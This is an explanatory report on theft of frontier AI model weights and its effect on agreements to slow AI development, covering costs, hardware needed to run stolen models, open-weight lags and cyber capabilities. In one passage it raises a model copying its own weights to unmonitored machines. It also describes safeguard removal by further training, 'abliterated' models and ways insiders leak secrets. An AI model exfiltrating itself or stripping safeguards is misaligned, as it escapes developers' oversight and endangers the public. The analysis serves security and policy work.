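# Theft of AI model weights and the stability of agreements to restrain frontier AI

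## What are model weights, and why does stealing them matter to an agreement to slow AI?

Model weights are the numbers in a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that determine what output it produces from a given input. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected computing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. A leading model has many billions of weights, which an automated process called training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the model.

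The frontier is the level of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Companies at the frontier, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. In 2026 the heads of some of these companies began to say publicly that development is moving too fast, and some researchers and campaigners want states to agree to slow or stop it. Such an agreement depends on each party believing that the others are holding back too. Theft could weaken that belief, because someone who stole the weights would gain frontier capability without doing the training that the agreement limits.

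### How developers make a model, and what it costs to run one

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with over 100 expert contributors, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong an algorithm shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

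Inference happens after training, whenever someone asks the finished model a question. The chips use the weights to compute an answer without changing the weights.

Training a leading model costs far more than running it on a single task. Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights and drew up a five-level scale of security for them, gave figures for both costs, though the models it used are now long out of date. It cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for over 15 trillion tokens, or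 about 12 trillion words.

Copying the weights costs even less. RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Training is expensive because it involves searching for the right numbers, and someone who copies those numbers doesn't have to repeat the search.

This is why RAND concentrated on weights and left training data and source code mostly aside. An actor without the weights can reproduce them only by assembling the chips, the data, and the developer's many improvements in method. An actor with the weights needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which it might be able to work out from the weights. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, added in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that published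 training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, so the true saving is probably a good deal larger than those figures.

The half-cent figure can mislead because it is the price of only one short answer. Newer "reasoning" systems work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing at the time of use, as Bengio and colleagues note. A thief would need little hardware to have a stolen model answer a few hundred questions, but a great deal to have it do the work of thousands of engineers.

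The developer also has no control over a copy on somebody else's machines, whereas it can watch for misuse and close accounts when customers use the model over the internet. Nevo pointed out that a thief can remove the model's trained-in refusals with some further training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, made the same point about models that anyone may download, calling their safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

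### What counts as a restraint agreement

A restraint agreement, as the term is used here, is any arrangement, formal or tacit, by which states or companies limit frontier AI development on condition that others do too. A signatory is an actor that has accepted the limits, and a non-signatory is one that has not. (For a tacit arrangement "signatory" is a loose word, since there is nothing to sign.) The main forms are these:

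- Under a cap on training compute, the parties promise not to train any model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a FLOP threshold.
- Under a halt, they stop advancing frontier capability altogether, for a fixed time or until they judge it safe to go on.
- In a coordinated slowdown, development continues, but the parties agree to hold down its pace.
- In a tacit understanding, each side holds back for as long as it believes that the other is doing so, without any text.

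The forms overlap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a halt, potentially for decades, achieved partly through compute caps. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, advocates the coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies have to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those who agreed.

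Tacit understandings about AI are harder to document, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an unwritten one ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their talks included the point. This is an example of a tacit understanding but not of one to slow AI, because it concerns only how armed forces use the technology.

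The arrangements companies have announced so far fit the definition poorly. Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed the steps as an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a board committee to review compliance. These steps control how a company works, and a company could take all of them while training as fast as it liked.

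*A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic did this on its own initiative and no rival has to do anything in return, so it is not mutual restraint. The delay is also connected to theft. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, claims that Anthropic's filing for its share listing had already cited protection against weight theft as the reason for the delay. The blogger also points out that nobody outside the company can check when pre-training was due to start or when it does start. That would be a serious defect in any agreement where rivals had to rely on the date.

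### Counting developers, and the other way in

People who think about restraint usually count developers, the actors that can train frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does so in passing when he describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Counting developers is practical for anyone verifying an agreement, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can hope to find. It also takes researchers with rare skills, and Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Running a finished model, known as inference, is harder to police. Scher and colleagues aim their controls mainly at training and concede that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

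The number of developers can also be used to estimate how long restraint could last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause on anyone else, they estimate that the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates seem to assume that whoever catches up trains its own model.

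Theft invalidates that assumption, because an actor that copies a frontier model's weights has a frontier model without needing training chips, a research staff or the developer's years of work. This report therefore uses the term "holder", alongside "developer", for any actor that possesses frontier weights, whether or not it could have trained them. Anthropic is both a developer and a holder of its models, while a criminal gang with a stolen copy is only a holder.

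An effective frontier actor is either a developer or a holder with enough chips and skill to use frontier weights at a scale that matters to others. Holding the weights is not enough, because they do nothing until somebody runs them. A state with large data centres and a stolen model could be an effective frontier actor without ever having been a developer. Whether a gang with stolen weights is one depends on what others fear from it, because a small number of chips could be enough to get help with a weapon but far too few to compete with a national economy. Deciding what scale matters to others therefore takes judgement, and the parties to an agreement could disagree about it in a particular case.

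### Who steals from whom

The consequences of a theft depend on the thief's relation to the agreement, and there are three cases to keep apart.

A state that has not signed the agreement has accepted no limit on its AI development and would not breach the agreement by stealing model weights, even if the theft broke other laws. It may have an intelligence service to steal the weights and data centres to use them. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement as one of two main threats to their proposal, though they mean countries that develop AI themselves.

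Non-state thieves include criminals, terrorists, ideological movements and anyone else without a government's resources. They would usually have far fewer chips than a government. Abuse is the larger worry here, and the one that concerned Nevo most, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. A group might also sell the file to a state or post it online, and nobody could then reverse its spread.

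The thief may itself be a signatory to the agreement. Suppose two states have capped training compute, and the one with the weaker models steals the other's best weights. It has not carried out a forbidden training run. Unless the agreement also covers possessing or using stolen weights, the thief may not have broken it, though the victim would probably disagree. The inspections that make an agreement credible might also help such a thief, since Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own plan.

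### Publication and distillation

Outsiders can obtain advanced capability from a developer in two other ways, and public argument often runs them together with theft.

One is deliberate publication. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, after which, as RAND notes, there is no value in guarding particular copies. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K3, which Moonshot says still trails the best closed models overall. Publication happens in the open and benefits everyone at the same time. Parties to an agreement could ban it and would see at once if a signatory broke the rule. Theft differs because it happens against the developer's will, possibly without its knowledge, and may benefit only the thief. Leaks fall in between, because an unauthorised copy becomes public. RAND counted at least one case by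 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The other is distillation, which means training one model (the "student") to imitate a large number of answers from another (the "teacher"), without using the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. They also say that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a more capable model to copy from, but that it can help advanced capabilities spread faster even when the teacher's weights are secret.

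Distillation has already caused a diplomatic dispute. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that American companies have complained to the authorities and that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. He adds that companies may find direct attacks simple enough to stop, but that it is much harder to stop distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model. For an agreement to restrain AI, the important difference from theft is that a distiller still needs chips and expertise to train a student model, which gains only part of the original's ability, whereas a thief gets the whole model.

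### Two claims about theft

The argument that theft endangers restraint rests mostly on two claims. The first is that theft lets an outsider skip years of development. Nevo said something close to this in 2024, when an interviewer asked him whether stolen weights would lose their value once the next generation of models appeared. He granted that this mattered for competition between countries, but thought that theft "might give an attacker years of advantage". He offered no calculation, and the size of the advantage must depend on how far behind the thief already was. He was also describing a race in which the leading developers keep improving their models. Under a halt they would stop, so a stolen model would stay at the frontier for as long as the halt held and nobody outside it built a better one.

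The other claim is that a single theft could end mutual restraint. Each party accepts limits because it expects the others to accept them. After a theft, an actor not bound by those limits has a model as good as the ones the parties stopped at, and it may be able to build on that model while they hold back. If one party then decides that the agreement no longer serves its interests and starts training again, the rest have the same reason to follow. Scher and colleagues describe a similar dilemma involving a secret project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task). Leaders might have to weigh the risk that the project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A theft would have this effect only if the parties discovered or at least suspected it, believed the thief could use the weights at a scale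 that threatened them, and preferred a return to racing over their other options.

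## What could a thief do with stolen weights, and what would it still lack?

Stolen weights don't come with the know-how to build a better model, and a thief with few chips can run them only on a small scale. How much these limits matter depends on what the thief wants the model for.

### What a thief could use the model for

The most direct use of stolen weights is to run the model on work that its developer would have refused to help with, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Criminals could use it to search for flaws in other people's software, a weapons programme to answer technical questions, and an intelligence service to sift intercepted messages. The intelligence work would probably take the most chips, because a state that wants to read a whole population's messages needs to run the model all day.

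*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post by Banerjee, lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the reasons for theft. He dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is best read as an informed first guess.

A thief could also adapt the model with further training, for instance on the thief's own language, files or software tools. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops free software for running large models, trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 for another 12 hours, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. This is only one test, and mathematics is unusually easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a model's size evidently doesn't prevent further training.

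Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing a model that the developer uses internally but hasn't released, if it speeds up AI research. In his invented example, a lagging country steals an internal OpenAI model that speeds up research fivefold, gets the same speed-up and has a much better chance of overtaking. Real models now do a good deal of AI research. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that by Anthropic's own measure its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 and collaborated with people on more than 90% of its research, but worked fully autonomously on none of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen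 months later.

It is less clear how much this speeds up the research. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if its models boosted productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' labour would be enough. It adds that better measurements would be hard but doable. Either way, a thief benefits only if it has AI research to speed up, people to direct it and chips for the experiments. A criminal gang has none of these, but a state with its own AI programme does. Under a halt, speeding up research could be the most damaging use of stolen weights, because a non-signatory could continue the research that the signatories had stopped.

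The thief's remaining options are to sell the model or to sell access to it. Banerjee supposes another state might pay $100 million or more for the model, but he doubts the market is large. He assumes only countries already competing in AI would buy, and open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of four months, from May 2026). Selling access to the public looks even less promising. A country such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI on price. If the thief offered a model that the developer had held back, Banerjee expects the developer would release its best model and win the customers back.

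A thief might also publish the weights because they believe all models should be open. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish them, because the developer could probably recognise its own model and the diplomatic damage would be serious. He also lists theft by the model itself, since a system that works against its developer's wishes might copy its own weights to machines that nobody monitors.

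A gang may pass stolen weights to a state, so the parties to a restraint agreement can't judge a theft only by the thief's resources.

### Getting the file to run

Before using the weights in any of these ways, the thief has to get the model working, which may mean reconstructing its architecture. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo called this and the thief's other requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

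In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one respondent expects the file to list every block of numbers with its size and probably a useful name, from which a specialist could guess much of the layout. Another is less confident and estimates that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into the design. That range is too wide to be of much use, but the same respondent notes that outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's open-weight model Gemma working properly, even though Google had published a paper and some imperfect code for it. These difficulties shrink if the thief takes code too, and the thread ends on the view that anyone who can reach the weights can very likely reach part of the code.

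The thief also needs serving software, which splits a large model across many chips and feeds it requests. Good software greatly increases the output of the same chips. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) cites an earlier result in which a better way of dividing up a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave five times the output of the usual method. NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* describes a test of programming tasks on 24 chips, in which a series of software improvements roughly tripled the output per chip.

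Much of this software is free. vLLM, another open-source project, reports 2,200 tokens a second from each H200 (an Nvidia chip one step newer than the H100) when running DeepSeek's models. A thief could download the same software, but its developers have tuned it to published models. If the stolen model had an unusual design, the thief's engineers would have to tune the software themselves and couldn't ask anyone for help.

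### What the weights leave out

A thief that gets this far has a model that works as well as the developer's. To build the next one, it would need what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to cover them. Some insights, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, concern training. Others improve a model after its main training or let it run on fewer chips.

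Better training methods are valuable because they let a developer do more with the same chips. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that pace holds for three years, a training run that once needed 1,000 chips will need fewer than 50. An actor with better methods can therefore train a more capable model without exceeding an agreement's FLOP threshold.

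Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing weights with stealing an insight. A thief can use stolen weights at once. A stolen insight doesn't provide a model, but the thief can apply it to every model it trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core of that technique before its publication could have made each of their later models much more useful.

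A stolen training recipe is of little use, though, to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to train models. Such a thief can only sell the recipe or use it to fill some narrow gap. DeepSeek's history shows that both methods and resources matter. The company trained competitive models with about a tenth of the usual computing, partly thanks to clever methods, and reported a cost of $5.6 million for one final training run. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

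Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, and RAND's standard for weights rules out storing them on laptops at all but the lowest of its five levels. A developer can't confine insights in the same way, because researchers need them for their daily work. They exist in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has worked with them. Weights take up terabytes, but a person can explain some of the most important ideas in a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

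Twenty experts took part in that study, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated how feasible various attacks were for attackers of different abilities. The catalogue has 44 routes. Most come from RAND's work on weights, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing employees out in conversation and learning things from people who have left the company. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference or over a drink. They thought some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, were open even to an amateur with a few days and $1,000. A newer risk is that a company's own AI assistant may show employees material from projects they have no permission to see.

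The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels this is little more than telling only those who need to know. At the highest level, which aims to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, it becomes drastic:

- Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.
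- All work on the protected insights takes place at approved secure sites, possibly with living quarters there.
- Researchers face restrictions on travel.

A company that adopted all this would find research much harder, since new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The experts largely agreed that the protection was needed and that it would disrupt research, but argued over whether it was worth the disruption. The study does not estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do, and its ratings are the judgements of twenty people. Still, its central contrast between a file and a body of knowledge is hard to dispute.

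Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", because the file contains the result of training and no record of how the developer arrived at it. On his view, a thief would have one model and little help in improving it. He makes an exception for models whose weights have absorbed the developer's secrets, which the thief could then learn by asking the model. Weights could absorb secrets if the developer trained the model on internal documents, or if the model keeps learning from its work after release.

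A commenter on the post doubted that this applies to current models, since they don't explain how their developers trained them and their training data probably doesn't include that information. That seems right for models sold to the public, though a version that a company trains for its own researchers could be different. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include control over the use of insights as training data among the basic measures at their second level. They also note that weights can reveal some of the innovations that produced them. In practice, the weights and the algorithmic secrets may not stay separate anyway, because, as Banerjee notes in an aside, an attacker who can steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets as well.

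A thief would also lack the training data, and could recover little of it from the weights. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Nevo cited a rumour that GPT-4 had needed more than ten terabytes of data. The thief could use the stolen model to generate new training data without the limits that a developer places on its customers but, as with any distillation, couldn't get beyond the frontier that way.

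The thief would also need people who know how to run a huge training project, and a stolen model can't yet replace them. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude does much of the work there, but under the direction of researchers the company already has. In a country with few such people, the model would be less well directed and have fewer experiments to work on.

### How many agents could a thief run?

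A thief would still need chips to run the model. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so the example here is a large open-weight model, Kimi K2. It has one trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). This reduces the computing needed, but the chips still have to hold all one trillion weights in memory.

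At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model takes up about 1 terabyte. The H100 version listed in *MoRE* (2026), a paper on model design, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of these chips have 1.28 terabytes, so they can run the model with about 0.28 terabytes left for the conversations it is processing. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require monitoring only for groups of chips larger than sixteen H100s.

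Chips with more memory reduce the number further. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, explains how to run a successor to Kimi K2 on a single machine with eight H200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives rental prices of $1.22 to $2.05 an hour for each H200, so the machine costs about $10 to $16 an hour. Bigger models need more chips. One set of instructions in NVIDIA's *kimi k3* specifies 32 H200s, which would rent for roughly $40 to $65 an hour at the same prices. Many private individuals could afford that, at least for a while.

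Sixteen chips hold only one copy of the file, but they can process several conversations at the same time. A more useful measure is therefore the number of agents (instances of the model, each working through a task) that a given number of chips can run at once.

DeepSeek has published figures that allow a rough estimate. Its model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about as much computing per token as Kimi K2. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) relays the totals for one day, when the model processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens a second in each conversation. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that a machine with eight H800s, a variant of the H100 made for the Chinese market, can process 73,700 input tokens a second or generate 14,800 output tokens a second.

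At those speeds, DeepSeek's traffic would have occupied about 95 machines for reading and 131 for writing, or some 1,800 chips. The model wrote 1.94 million tokens a second on average, enough for about 93,000 simultaneous conversations at 21 tokens a second each, or roughly 50 per chip.

Agents that do research or engineering place heavier demands on chips than people who chat. SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek's R1 model at a faster pace of 50 tokens a second for each user, with 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written. Each H200 processed 982 tokens a second. The model wrote only a ninth of those, about 109 a second, so one chip could serve two users. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, each H100 processed just 74 tokens a second in the same test, so each user would need six chips. The H100's smaller memory is probably a large part of the reason, since eight H100s can't hold the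 model at 8 bits per weight.

| Chips | At DeepSeek's rate for ordinary traffic (H800) | At SemiAnalysis' faster pace (H200) | At SemiAnalysis' faster pace (H100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | up to 800 agents | 35 agents | 2 or 3 agents |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 2,200 | 165 |
| 100,000 | 5 million | 220,000 | 16,500 |
| Chips needed for 30,000 agents | 600 | 14,000 | 180,000 |

All of these numbers are approximate, and the 800 is almost certainly too high. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that models of this type become economical only when many people use them at once. Different requests use different parts of the model, so the chips have to load nearly all of it whether they serve a few dozen users or thousands. To spread that loading over enough users and store all their conversations, the operator needs more than one machine. A thief with sixteen chips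 couldn't reach DeepSeek's efficiency, and the 0.28 terabytes of spare memory would limit the thief too.

Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, a figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By the most favourable estimate, a thief could run that many agents on only 600 chips. But that estimate assumes ordinary customer traffic, and agents often have to work with much longer contexts. NVIDIA used about 200,000 tokens in its test of programming tasks, 25 times as many as SemiAnalysis. Anthropic's models may also be larger than Kimi K2.

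A thief could also need fewer chips because agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, and because newer chips are faster. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, a more recent Nvidia chip handled 1,779 tokens a second in the same test, which would cut the number needed for 30,000 agents to about 7,600.

A thief would therefore probably need thousands or tens of thousands of recent chips. At the quoted prices, renting 14,000 H200s would cost between $150 million and $250 million a year, and that would match only Anthropic's agents. The company has more chips for the experiments that the agents work on, for training and for paying customers, and a thief that wanted to compete with it would need chips for these too.

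Almost any thief could afford the single machine at $10 to $16 an hour. Only a state or a large company could find the 14,000 chips needed to rival a laboratory and keep them running, though several already have far more than that. A slowdown might also reduce the number of chips needed. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on pace, and if it ran fewer agents as a result, a thief outside the agreement could keep up with fewer chips.

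## How much time would a theft save, and for whom?

A theft saves the time the thief would otherwise have waited for an equally good model. For most actors, that wait ends when a company publishes an open-weight model of the same quality. An actor with a strong AI programme might get there sooner by training its own. Whether a theft gives "years of advantage", as Nevo puts it, therefore depends on how far open-weight models and rival programmes trail the frontier.

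### How far behind the alternatives are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, regardless of country, trailed the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps secret) by an average of four months in early 2026.

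For hacking, the lag seems to be about the same or a little longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates it at four to seven months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI is less confident in the network result because it comes from fewer tests.

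In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap appeared to be closing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has widened again.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tended to find longer lags in general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. A few months earlier, CAISI had placed another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

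The most recent figures conflict. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models, found lags of two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old when Kimi was released. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to distil American models. It cites an Artificial Analysis index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65.

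The estimates conflict partly because they use different tests. Raschka uses an early version of an Artificial Analysis index so that he can compare old and new models on the same scale, but Artificial Analysis has since added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. A CAISI test gives some reason to prefer the longer estimates. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and never published, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

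### From a lag to a wait

Researchers measure all these lags backwards, by taking a new open-weight model and finding out when a closed model first did as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that this differs from the distance to the current frontier. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model had reached 60. A thief would steal the model that scored 60, and would save the time open-weight models would otherwise take to get from 51 to 60.

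Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of that wait. Open-weight models were four months behind in time but 8 ECI points behind in score, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Since September 2024, Epoch AI calculates, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. If open-weight models improve at the same pace, they need about seven months to gain 8 points. (The backward lag is probably shorter because the frontier moves in jumps.)

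The wait would be shorter if open-weight models were improving faster than closed ones, and the software organisation Mozilla believes they are. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task an open-weight model can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the work as partly advocacy. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate, well short of the years Nevo spoke of, at least while everyone is still racing.

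### Models that the developer keeps back

Most of these comparisons involve publicly available models. A developer may have a better one that it uses internally or gives only to selected customers, and a thief inside the company's network could take that instead. The thief would then also gain the time between the theft and the model's release, if the developer ever released it.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release in April 2026, gives an idea of how large the extra lead can be. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into the most powerful attack it can. Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for the publicly available GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. On CAISI's unpublished software test, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. But on postgraduate science questions the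 two models were almost level, at 93% and 91%. So the value of stealing Mythos Preview would have depended heavily on what the thief wanted it for.

Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking tests and likewise concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). AISI cautions that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. By July 2026 they hadn't. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but in none of the 41 cases achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it in 20 cases on average. Measuring the lag in months can hide a difference like this, where the free alternative failed every time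 at the most dangerous part of the job.

### Four thieves

A rival with its own frontier programme, such as a large Chinese company working with its government, would save about seven months by Epoch's average. It might save less if it already had a better model that it hadn't released. This kind of thief is the best placed to build on what it stole, because it already does frontier research. But in an open race it would stay level only until the victim's next model came out, unless it stole again or had used the time to improve its own model. Its access to chips also limits it. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

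Seven months could still matter a great deal politically. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. On that argument, a theft that erased the lead would leave no room for a slowdown. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead they would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China matters more than the measured gap. If so, even a theft that saved China little time could have a large political effect once it became known.

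For a middle power with large data centres but no frontier model, a theft would save only about seven months compared with downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it can do today, or more if it stole a withheld model. Training an equal model itself might take a couple of years, if it could train one at all, so "years" is closer to right for this thief than for any other. It could use the downloaded model openly in its universities and companies, but it would probably keep a stolen one for secret government work, because the developer might recognise it. A few months' lead in that work may or may not be worth the trouble. After the theft, it would still lack people with experience of building frontier models.

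This thief would shorten the warning that signatories get. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-signatory that starts far behind and acquires enough chips to train a model at an agreement's limit, but still has to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that parties be able to withdraw on four months' notice, so they have time to stay ahead. A middle power that already had the data centre and then stole the weights would not give them that time.

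A sanctioned state with skilled hackers and few chips, such as North Korea, would want the model mainly for more hacking. It already has a good open-weight alternative, so a theft would again save it months, but a stolen Mythos Preview would have given it the code execution that Kimi K3 couldn't achieve. It could carry out a small number of attacks with few chips. At list prices, each of AISI's long runs against the simulated network cost only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the state would still need enough hardware to load the model. If it can't assemble the hardware for Kimi K3, whose file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, it probably couldn't run a stolen frontier model either.

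AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If the sanctioned state steals a model soon after its developer finishes it, the defenders lose most of that time.

A criminal group gains the least for ordinary crime. It can download a capable model whose safeguards somebody has already removed: CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the term for such versions, "abliterated". GLM-5.2 didn't need even that, since it never refused CAISI's requests to develop exploits. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed AISI's whole network attack in one of ten attempts,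 which suggests that it can break into small, poorly defended companies once someone has got it inside. (The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so a real one would be harder.)

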